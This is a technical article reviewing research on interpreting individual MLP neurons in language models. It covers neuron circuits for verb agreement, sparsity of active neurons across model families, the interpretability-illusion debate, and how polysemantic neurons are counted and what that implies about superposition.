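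Using both measures reveals duplicate neurons. If neurons A and B carry the same information and either is enough, a circuit with only A has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, because B is still enough when A is off.

### About 200 neurons for singular and plural

Arora and colleagues used these measures to compare neurons with other units in Llama 3.1 8B. Their four tasks all require the model to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb:

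| What comes before the verb | Example | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subject | The parents | are | is |
| A subject inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| A subject followed by a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| A subject followed by a preposition and noun | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

The score m is the right verb's logit (its value before conversion to probabilities) minus the wrong verb's. For each task, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the relevant noun was singular or plural. They then took the top k neurons as the circuit, mean-ablated the rest, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs.

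The study also compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features. With a standard ranking method, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than the features did. With RelP, a better method, this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That count includes a neuron once for each token position where it appears, so the number of distinct neurons can be lower. Neurons also gave much smaller circuits than layer outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in Llama when the researchers used zero ablation.

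A circuit of 200 neurons out of 458,752 is very small, but its task is also narrow. Mean ablation preserves whatever information the test sentences share, such as that a verb is likely to come next, so the circuit only has to supply whether the verb should be singular or plural. The attention layers, which aren't part of these circuits, also keep running.

### How RelP ranks neurons

Ablating neurons one at a time would take 458,752 runs per sentence. A gradient is much cheaper. It estimates how much the score would change for a small change in each activation, and a single backward pass through the model gives it for every neuron. A neuron's attribution score is then

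(activation on the original sentence − activation on the changed sentence) × gradient

The difficulty is that the change in activation may be large, and the gradient may be quite different by the end of it. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points along the way, which took ten backward passes in this study. RelP uses one pass but simplifies the model's nonlinear steps when it calculates the gradient:

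- In normalisation, it treats the number that divides the vector as a constant.
- In attention, it treats the weights that say how much each token contributes as constants.
- It writes SiLU(z) as z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and treats σ(z) as a constant.
- Where a gated neuron multiplies its gate side by its up side, it halves the gradient.

The last rule prevents double counting. Suppose the gate side is 2 and the up side is 3. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3, or about 5.3. Multiplying each side by its own gradient gives 5.3 for each, so the two sides together would get credit for 10.6. Halving the gradients makes the credits add up to the activation.

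These simplifications affect only the choice of neurons, because Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness and completeness on the original model. A poor ranking of neurons would make circuits look larger than they need to be.

RelP can also score the connections between neurons, which were less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, keeping faithfulness above 80% took roughly 100,000 connections.

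### From Dallas to Austin

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues looked for intermediate steps in reasoning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens. The researchers picked 23 of these neurons that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Researchers in an earlier study had used transcoders to find the same six groups in another model.

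To test each group of neurons, they multiplied its activations by numbers between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", at least one multiplier changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state.

One neuron, in layer 23, had a consistent effect across the whole dataset. Its automatic description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Varying its activation between zero and twice the normal value switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

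This is good evidence that single neurons can have large and intelligible effects, but it doesn't show how common such effects are. The researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand because the neurons' descriptions made sense, and they also chose the multiplier for each group. The neurons in these groups don't match concepts one-to-one either. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un".

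### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons a model needs to process ordinary text, rather than to do a single task. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons per layer. On each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss on ordinary text rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%.

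This result means that a neuron's weak activations have little effect on average, which fits the earlier finding that strong ones matter most. Tigges and colleagues count an activation as strong if it is above the neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons, because the 320 neurons are different for each token. As with their neuron descriptions, an average over ordinary text could hide larger losses on unusual text.

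On 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai published a reply that extends the test to 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The reply fixes the rise in loss at 2.9% and measures how many neurons each model has to keep.

In all four families of dense models, larger models need a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the *number* of neurons per token rises in every family:

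| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest model does, but a larger number of them, because it has 36 times as many neurons and the share falls by less than half. Completely explaining a single prediction of the largest model would require accounting for about 4,600 neurons in each layer.

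The comparison sets a slightly stricter limit for large models, because they usually start with a lower loss and a 2.9% rise is therefore smaller in absolute terms. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one has a loss of 2, the small model's loss may rise by 0.087 and the large one's by only 0.058. A fixed absolute limit would probably reduce the increase in the number of neurons, but the difference in limits seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

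inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched and didn't include in the 7.8%. Including it raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps to about 18%. The figures fit a shared expert with 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. If all the neurons compete on equal terms, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss. This is still sparse, and less than any dense Gemma 3 model needs, but it's noticeably more than 7.8%.

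Verb agreement needed only 200 neurons, while one token of ordinary text needed 286,000, partly because the models differ but mostly because the tests measure different things. In the verb agreement test, the neurons that are kept have to preserve one choice between two words, and the rest are replaced with averages. In the test on ordinary text, they have to preserve the probability of whatever token comes next, and the rest are set to zero.

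### 27 named neurons in GPT-2 Small

Ablation can also show that a neuron with an obvious meaning does very little. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tried to account for all 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small and named 27 of them. Seven fire on most ordinary text, each responding to a different sign that the text is predictable, such as a clause that continues after "and". The other 20 form what Balogh calls an exception handler. One of these, an indicator neuron, has an activation above 1 on 11.3% of tokens, typically word fragments where it isn't yet clear what comes next.

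The table shows how much each part of the exception handler contributes to the size of the layer's output on those tokens, and how perplexity changes when Balogh sets that part to zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so higher is worse.

| What the neurons do | Neurons | Share of output size | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote common words such as "the" and "in" | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
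| Suppress wrong candidates | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |

The first five neurons, which include the indicator, produce more than half of the output but have little effect on average. Removing the indicator alone changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. The indicator reliably shows which state the layer is in but doesn't control that state. Balogh compares it to a vote counter whose removal wouldn't change the result of an election.

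Balogh also tested "knowledge neurons", an idea from an earlier study that used integrated gradients to find neurons in BERT that seemed to store facts. Balogh applied the same method to 20 factual prompts in this layer of GPT-2 Small, and it kept selecting the same few neurons, whatever the fact. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero *raised* the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. These neurons had a large influence on the answer, as their attribution scores suggested, but they pushed the model towards common words and away from the fact.

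The other 3,040 or so neurons have no names, and Balogh describes the layer's knowledge as spread over them. The evidence for this is weaker. Their summed contributions ranked the right answer among the ten most likely tokens for only 18 of 160 facts, mostly where the wording leaves few options, as in "300,000 km per" followed by "second". For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. Balogh concludes that most facts reach this layer through attention and that the layer only strengthens or weakens them. So the result doesn't show that the layer stores facts across thousands of neurons, or that the unnamed neurons have no features, since Balogh didn't try to break them down with a sparse autoencoder. The study also covers only one small model and one kind of text, and Balogh found no similar structure in the model's earlier layers.

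### A swap that works for the wrong reason

When researchers look for a direction instead of a single neuron, they usually replace its value on one input with its value on another and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this swap can produce the expected change even if the model doesn't normally use the direction.

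Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output depends on x only through the third unit. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and replace their component along one direction with the component from a run on x = 5, where the units are (5, 0, 5). If the direction is the third unit, the hidden units become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, the same as for x = 5. Now suppose the direction is halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the swap adds 4/√2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0). The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. The swap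 turned the difference in the first unit into activity in the second, which is never active on a real input.

MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, each has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the space of neuron activations have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention layers pass along information about the order of the names, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. They nevertheless trained a direction in that MLP's activations so that swapping the activation along it between sentences with the names in opposite orders would make the model favour the wrong name.

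| What they swapped in the layer-8 MLP | Fall in the right name's lead over the wrong one |
|---|---|
| All the neurons | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% |
| Only the part of it that can't | 0% |

Swapping one direction had a large effect, while swapping every neuron in the layer, which includes that direction, slightly helped the right answer. If the model normally relied on the layer for the order of the names, swapping all of it should have mattered too. By contrast, a direction trained in the residual stream had an effect of 140.7%, enough to make the wrong name more likely than the right one on average, and 127.5% remained after the researchers removed the part that the next weights map to zero.

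Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. The trained direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a direction can still matter, because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, and three effects of this size would together be enough to change it.

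Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the part of a direction that has no effect on the output is an unreliable check, because it can lead researchers to reject a good direction. In the small network, even the third unit has such a part: (0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the first vector on the right adds 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0 to the output. They calculate that a swap along the second vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, but they leave out the rescaling to length 1 that the definition of a swap requires. With rescaling, the swap raises the output to the full 5, but so does a swap along the remaining part of the misleading direction. The check therefore doesn't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, with or without rescaling.

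Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because the hidden layer is linear and a rotation could make the misleading direction the real one. In a language model, it is more informative to compare the swap with a swap of the whole layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, so the random-weights baseline described earlier is useful here too.

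The risk is greatest for directions and groups of neurons that researchers find by training them to change the answer. These can combine one neuron's variation with another's effect, which a single neuron can't do. But multiplying a single neuron's activation by 4 or −4 can still push the model into a state that no real input produces, so the test shows what the neuron can do, which may not be what it normally does. Setting the neuron to a value it takes on similar inputs is a safer test.

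### Few active neurons can still share features

Sparse use of neurons and one neuron per feature can each occur without the other. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 5,000 features, each of which activates its own random set of ten neurons. If three features are present on a token, at most 30 neurons are active, or 3% of the layer. That is very sparse, but each neuron responds to about 50 features. If each of the 1,000 neurons instead has its own feature, and 400 of those features are present on a typical token, the match is perfect but 40% of the neurons are active.

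Some neurons in the verb circuits match a feature well, and others match poorly. In a circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 17 whose positive activations are on plural nouns in several languages. Another important neuron, in layer 30, responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. The circuit depends on both, although only the first looks like a neuron for the plural. For factual recall, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

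To link the two claims, researchers would have to test the neurons in a circuit against specific features. If the layer-17 neuron stands for "plural noun", it should fire on nearly all plural nouns in new text and on little else. Setting it to its value for a singular noun, without changing any other neuron, should make the model treat the noun as singular wherever that matters, for example in a later choice between "they" and "it", and should leave unrelated predictions unchanged. The "say a capital" neuron passes part of this test, because changing it alone often changes the answer, but nobody has shown that it affects only questions about capitals. Estimating how many neurons pass would also require a random sample, because researchers picked the best-known examples for being easy to understand.

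## Whether a neuron has one job or several

The most famous polysemantic neuron belongs to an image model and responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard interpretation that, as far as anyone can tell, the neuron doesn't respond to anything cats and cars share, and responds to both by coincidence.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this and similar examples, and that most neurons in current language models have one main job. Whether that is true depends on how one counts jobs, and later studies count them in quite different ways.

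### The case for one main job

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of signed neurons have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with trillions of parameters.

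Part of Cammarata's case concerns InceptionV1, an early image classifier. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper he co-wrote, described a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The paper presented this as superposition, in which the network stored the car in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could read it out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure.

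He blames the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1 on its architecture and weak tools. When he trained a version with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated things when they run out of neurons, because the small versions would then have had the strangest mixtures.

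This is good evidence against superposition in those image models, but it doesn't settle the question for language models. Even without superposition, a neuron could have several jobs. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) makes a more theoretical argument about language models. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also notes that VPD, a method for dividing a model's weights into components, yielded fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. This argument would explain why neurons don't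 have to share features, though a neuron can still combine several for other reasons.

### Offshoots, thresholds and the counts of 2023

According to Cammarata, most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

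He acknowledges that the 90% depends on the layer, on what counts as one thing, and especially on how far one looks into weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the sets he has examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, but he warns that these samples are relatively small. The standard is also looser, since a neuron with two related jobs meets it.

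The tool reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was responding to "boat" being about to come next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the text before the token. Cammarata says that closer inspection of "unrelated jobs" almost always reveals something like this.

A closer check should include the neurons that seemed to have one job as well as the rest. Suppose a first pass finds that 80 of 100 neurons have one job, and a closer look at the other 20 shows that 10 of them do too. If nobody looks as closely at the 80, the count of neurons with one job can only go up, even though some of the 80 might have a second job that the first pass missed.

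Cammarata contrasts his estimate of 90% with two results from 2023: the median score of 0 out of 14 for neurons in the study by Bricken and colleagues, and the roughly 1.7% of neurons that were interpretable, by the most generous measure, in the OpenAI project he started. The models and tools have improved a great deal since then, but his estimate is of how many neurons have one main theme in their strongest activations, which neither study measured. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore doesn't show how much easier to interpret neurons have become.

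### Counting modes

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues published a companion paper with a more systematic way to count. They compare what a neuron does in each context, and treat the similarity of the texts as a secondary question. Roughly, the method has four steps:

1. Take passages in which the neuron is active.
2. In each passage, trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output. These connections form a small circuit around the neuron, called a subcircuit.
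3. Work out what each subcircuit computes.
4. Cluster the subcircuits. Each cluster is one mode of the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the great majority of the neuron's causal effect. The others have a small number of modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions.

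*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) had already split neurons by their circuits, dividing polysemantic neurons in image models into purer features. *NeuronScope*, by contrast, clusters a neuron's activations by meaning, and in one example separates "contextual causation" from "prepositional usage". If such a neuron fired on "from" in both "died from cold" and "came from Paris", a circuit-based method might count only one mode, because later neurons might use both activations in the same way.

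Comparing circuits relies less on human judgment, because the comparison is based on whether the model processes two contexts similarly. But someone still has to decide how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one mode. Suppose a neuron is active in three kinds of context. The subcircuits for the first two overlap by 70%, and each overlaps with the third by 40%. If the method merges subcircuits that overlap by more than 80%, the neuron has three modes. With a threshold of 50% it has two, and with a threshold of 30% it has one.

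Whether a neuron appears to have one job or several also depends on whether its activations are weighted by their effect. Suppose a neuron is active in 60 passages about chess and 40 about rivers, and switching it off does ten times as much damage in a chess passage as in a river passage. Chess then accounts for 60% of the activations but 94% of the effect. Weighted by effect, the neuron has one dominant mode, although a person reading its examples would find two unrelated topics.

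Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as baselines. These matter because any method that clusters activations will return some number of modes for any input. A random direction in the layer mixes many neurons, so it should have many functions. If the method also found one dominant mode for most random directions, the low counts for neurons would reflect the clustering method rather than the neurons. The gap between the counts for neurons and random directions therefore matters more than the count for neurons alone.

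Random directions can be too weak a baseline. A mixture of thousands of neurons is slightly active on nearly everything, so it may look incoherent for that reason alone. A stronger baseline would be the summed activations of two neurons from the same layer. The sum would be about as sparse as a real neuron, and an accurate test should usually find at least two modes in it.

The essay and the paper aren't independent of each other, since Cammarata is an author of both. They do use different models and methods.

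### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap counted a neuron's jobs in another way, by asking what it contributes to the output. This is simpler in one way, because a neuron has only one write vector. They describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. A neuron adds its write vector in a similar way, and the context determines how much of it is added.

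To find out what a write vector means, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens uses Jacobians, the matrices that show the effects of small changes, and averages those from a middle layer over many token positions to get a single matrix J for that layer. As *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* explains, the lens then applies the model's final normalisation and its output weights U. For a write vector w, this amounts to

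token scores = U · norm(Jw)

The reading consists of the highest-scoring tokens, with −w used in place of w when the neuron's activation is negative. Unlike multiplying w directly by the output weights, this method partly accounts for what later layers do to the vector.

But the average can hide effects that vary by context. If later layers turn a write vector into a push towards "John" in half of all contexts and an equal push away from it in the other half, the two cancel and "John" disappears from the reading. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients from some token positions also corrupt the average. Their improved version fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster of activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. The reviewer who described the lens also expects many false positives, either from errors in the method or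 from people misinterpreting it.

Shone and Dunlap used this lens and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their example is the "John" neuron, whose gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the same vector, −w, for both the password cracker and the Gospel author.

Requiring a neuron to have only one job at a time is a much weaker test than requiring it to have only one job ever. With a given sign, a neuron adds the same vector every time, so the weaker test mainly checks whether that vector has one coherent meaning, not whether the contexts that trigger the neuron are related. The table compares the "John" neuron with two invented ones.

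| Neuron | When it is active | What it promotes | Two unrelated concepts at once? | Unrelated concepts in different contexts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | Password cracking, the Gospels | "John" in both | No | Not in its output, but its inputs are unrelated |
| Invented neuron 1 | Positive on chess, negative on rivers | "rook", then "water" | No | Yes |
| Invented neuron 2 | Chess | "rook" and "water" together | Yes | No, the same pair every time |

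Only the last neuron counts against single meanings in the test. The first invented neuron would also do well in Cammarata's count, because each of its signs has one job. The 1% is a share of sampled cases, so if the sample covers many neurons, the figure could come from a few neurons that always add two concepts or from many that occasionally do.

Two further results support the idea that write vectors have stable meanings. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers had thought that models represent a concept differently from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. In the companion piece, write vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also conclude that facts are still readable even though each is spread over many neurons,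 because those neurons generally stand for related concepts.

### Splitting one neuron's weights

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) assume that most neurons combine several concepts. Their method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weight vector into parts called vocabulary channels. It uses only the weights, without running the model on any text.

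The method uses a statistic called kurtosis. Multiplying a weight vector by the model's output weights gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of these scores after shifting and scaling them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close together. For example, it is about 98 if 10 tokens out of 1,000 score 1 and the others score 0, but 1 if half score 1 and half score 0. Neurons that earlier work had identified as standing for one concept tend to have high kurtosis. In OLMo-7B, the median such neuron had higher kurtosis than about 95% of random neurons from the same layers.

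ROTATE therefore looks for a rotated copy v of the weight vector w that has high kurtosis without moving too far from w. It minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cosine similarity of v and w

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. The result is the first channel. The method then hides the tokens that score highest on it, so that the next run finds something else, and repeats this 50 times.

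Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To test the gate vector, they took the 1,000 inputs that activated each neuron most and assigned each input to the channel it aligned with best. Removing that channel from the weights brought the activation on those inputs close to zero, while removing a different channel left it nearly unchanged. To test the write vector, they had the model put the vector into words before and after removing a channel. Removing a channel made its own tokens 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with a lot of variation.

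The first result follows partly from assigning each input to the channel it aligned with best, but that assignment doesn't guarantee a clean separation. Suppose w = (1, 1), with channels (1, 0) and (0, 1). On the input (3, 0), the dot product with w is 3. Removing the first channel reduces it to 0, and removing the second leaves it at 3. On the input (2, 2), removing either channel would halve the dot product. The clean separation in the experiment therefore means that strong inputs tend to align with one channel at a time.

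That fits the idea that a neuron has several separable parts, but it doesn't show that the parts are unrelated. A neuron for Colorado could have one channel for "Denver" and another for "Rockies". ROTATE also makes 50 attempts for every weight vector, so the number of channels doesn't measure how many jobs a neuron has. In another test, a judge saw an input and had to pick the right channel description out of five. It succeeded 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the four wrong descriptions came from other neurons, so the judge could have succeeded by recognising the neuron's general theme.

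The method also seems to conflict with the 1% that Shone and Dunlap report. Avrahamy and colleagues point out that when a neuron fires, it writes all of its output channels at once. If each channel were an unrelated concept, nearly every neuron would add several unrelated concepts at once. Both results can be right if most of a neuron's channels are variations on one theme, or if the J-lens shows only the strongest channels. A judge could test this by rating how related a neuron's channels are, compared with channels from different neurons.

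A neuron's extra jobs may show up in its weaker activations. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channels into two descriptions per neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative. A judge preferred these to the Transluce descriptions 63% to 69% of the time on inputs ranked from 100th to 500th by activation, a larger margin than on the strongest inputs.

### Who decides what counts as one concept

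All of these counts depend on a judgement about whether two things are related. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one considers a single concept. Cammarata gives the example of similar idioms in two languages, which one person would count as one thing and another as two. He doesn't think this matters much, and cares more about why things share a neuron.

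A determined judge can find a connection between almost any two things a neuron responds to. Allowing offshoots makes this easier, because each response only has to be related to the one before. A bat is used in cricket, a cricket is an insect, and insects damage crops, so a neuron for bats and crop damage could pass as having a single job with two offshoots. A neuron's training history offers a better test, since one can check whether the neuron began responding to "diy" after "iy" and before "do it yourself". But every neuron acquires its responses in some order, so a plausible order isn't enough, and the intermediate steps should also be predictable in advance.

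People easily find patterns in this kind of material. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, people found patterns about as often in sentences that strongly activated a random direction as in those that strongly activated a single unit, but much less often in random sentences. Comparing neurons only with random texts would therefore be too easy a test. Language models used as judges may invent connections even more readily than people do.

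A blind comparison could measure how often this happens. The judge would read sets of passages without knowing their source and decide whether each set shows one job, two related jobs or unrelated ones. Some sets would come from a single signed neuron, others from a random direction. The most useful sets would combine equal numbers of passages from two neurons in the same layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, both neurons should belong to the same expert, because inneratom-ai found that a router's sorting can make expert neurons look selective.

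Suppose the judge finds one job in 90% of the sets from single neurons and in a share f of the mixtures. If the judge never misses a neuron that really has one job, and a neuron with several jobs looks like a mixture, then the true share of neurons with one job is

(0.9 − f) / (1 − f)

| Mixtures that the judge calls one job | True share of neurons with one job |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 40% | 83% |
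| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

Cammarata's estimate would hold up if the judge were fairly gullible, but not if the judge could find something in common among nearly any passages. Comparing single neurons with mixtures also avoids having to define a concept, because a lenient judge will group together more passages from both, and only the difference between them matters.

A second stage could test the judge's explanations. The judge would read half of a neuron's passages and write down the concept they seem to share. Another judge would then use that description to pick out the other half from a set that also includes passages that activate similar neurons. An explanation invented to connect bats with crops would be little help in finding the neuron's other passages. The test should cover both weak and strong activations and report results separately for each, because the studies differ most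 on this point.

inneratom-ai announced a labelling study of the 90% estimate on 28 November 2026 and has yet to publish the results. If it includes artificial mixtures, it could show how much of the 90% comes from the neurons and how much from the judge.

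## What a failed search shows about how features are organised

Suppose a researcher tests 300 proposed features on one layer of a language model. The search is sound, because it uses enough text and finds most of the artificial matches planted in the data, but it finds no neuron for any of the 300. A common conclusion is that the layer uses superposition. The argument goes like this:

1. The 300 features are ones the model uses.
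2. None of them has its own neuron.
3. So the model spreads each feature over several neurons.
4. So the layer holds more features than it has neurons, in superposition.

The search only shows that no feature has its own neuron. Every other step needs separate evidence.

### From spread-out features to superposition

Elhage and colleagues give an exact condition for superposition when features are directions. If each feature's direction is a column of a matrix W, the layer has superposition if WᵀW has no inverse. This happens when at least one direction is a weighted sum of the others, which is unavoidable when there are more features than neurons.

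A feature can be spread over several neurons without meeting this condition. Suppose feature A adds (2, 1) to the activations of two neurons, and feature B adds (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both features, so neither neuron matches just one of them. But a later layer can recover each feature exactly:

A = (2a₁ − a₂)/3

B = (2a₂ − a₁)/3

If only A is present, the activations are (2, 1), and the formulas give 1 and 0. If both are present, the activations are (3, 3), and the formulas give 1 and 1. The two neurons therefore represent the two features without interference.

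In a larger layer, the same arrangement could make any search for single neurons fail. If 100 independent, equally common features lie along perpendicular directions, each spread evenly over the same 100 neurons, every neuron has a correlation of only 0.1 or −0.1 with every feature. ReLU neurons limit this somewhat because their activations are never negative. Two features that each raise those activations from zero can be perpendicular only if they use different neurons. This limit doesn't apply to gated neurons or to features whose directions aren't perpendicular, like A and B.

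Superposition can also occur when every feature has a match. Suppose a gated neuron's positive activations represent chess and its negative activations represent rivers. This counts as superposition because the neuron stores two features in one dimension, and their directions, 1 and −1, are multiples of each other. But if the positive and negative activations are treated as two separate signed neurons, each one matches its feature perfectly.

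The size of a dictionary doesn't show how many features a layer has. In 2023, Anthropic trained dictionaries with more features than neurons because its researchers already believed the layer probably used superposition. Counting only the features that recur in a second training run is a better measure, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's count more than tripled when they changed the training method.

### Other reasons for finding no match

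A search for a matching neuron may fail because the model doesn't represent the proposed feature. Suppose a layer represents only the last digit of a number, and a researcher looks for "prime number". No single neuron matches, but a probe that uses several neurons seems to work. Of the numbers from 1 to 100, 40 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and 23 of these are prime, while only two of the other 60 are. Guessing that a number is prime whenever it ends in one of those four digits is therefore right 81% of the time. The researcher might conclude that the layer spreads "prime" over several neurons, although it doesn't represent primes. A better test would compare numbers with the same last digit, such as 61, which is prime, and 91, which is 7 × 13.

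A model may also use a feature without representing it in the neurons of the layer under test. For example, a passage might be in French, and attention could carry that information past a layer whose neurons only do arithmetic.

The feature may also be encoded nonlinearly. Suppose two neurons are each active half of the time, independently, and a feature is present when exactly one of them is active. Neither neuron correlates with the feature, and no weighted sum of their activations separates the cases with the feature from those without it. A later layer could still compute the feature with one more nonlinear step.

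*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives evidence that language models can respond nonlinearly to directions. Hewitt trained a vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the multiple of it added to the model's activations. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. In a simple linear code, a larger multiple would strengthen the same feature, and the sum would give both features. But training selected these vectors for their unusual effects, and they may push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. The results therefore don't show that the model normally stores its features this way.

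A layer can also use a compositional code. With ten neurons for colours and ten for vehicles, it can represent 100 combinations, such as "red car", without a neuron for any of them. If each combination counts as a feature, the layer has 100 features in 20 dimensions, so it uses superposition. If only colours and vehicles count, it has 20 features, each with its own neuron. The activations are the same in both descriptions, but one could decide between them by checking whether the model ever treats "red car" as more than the sum of "red" and "car".

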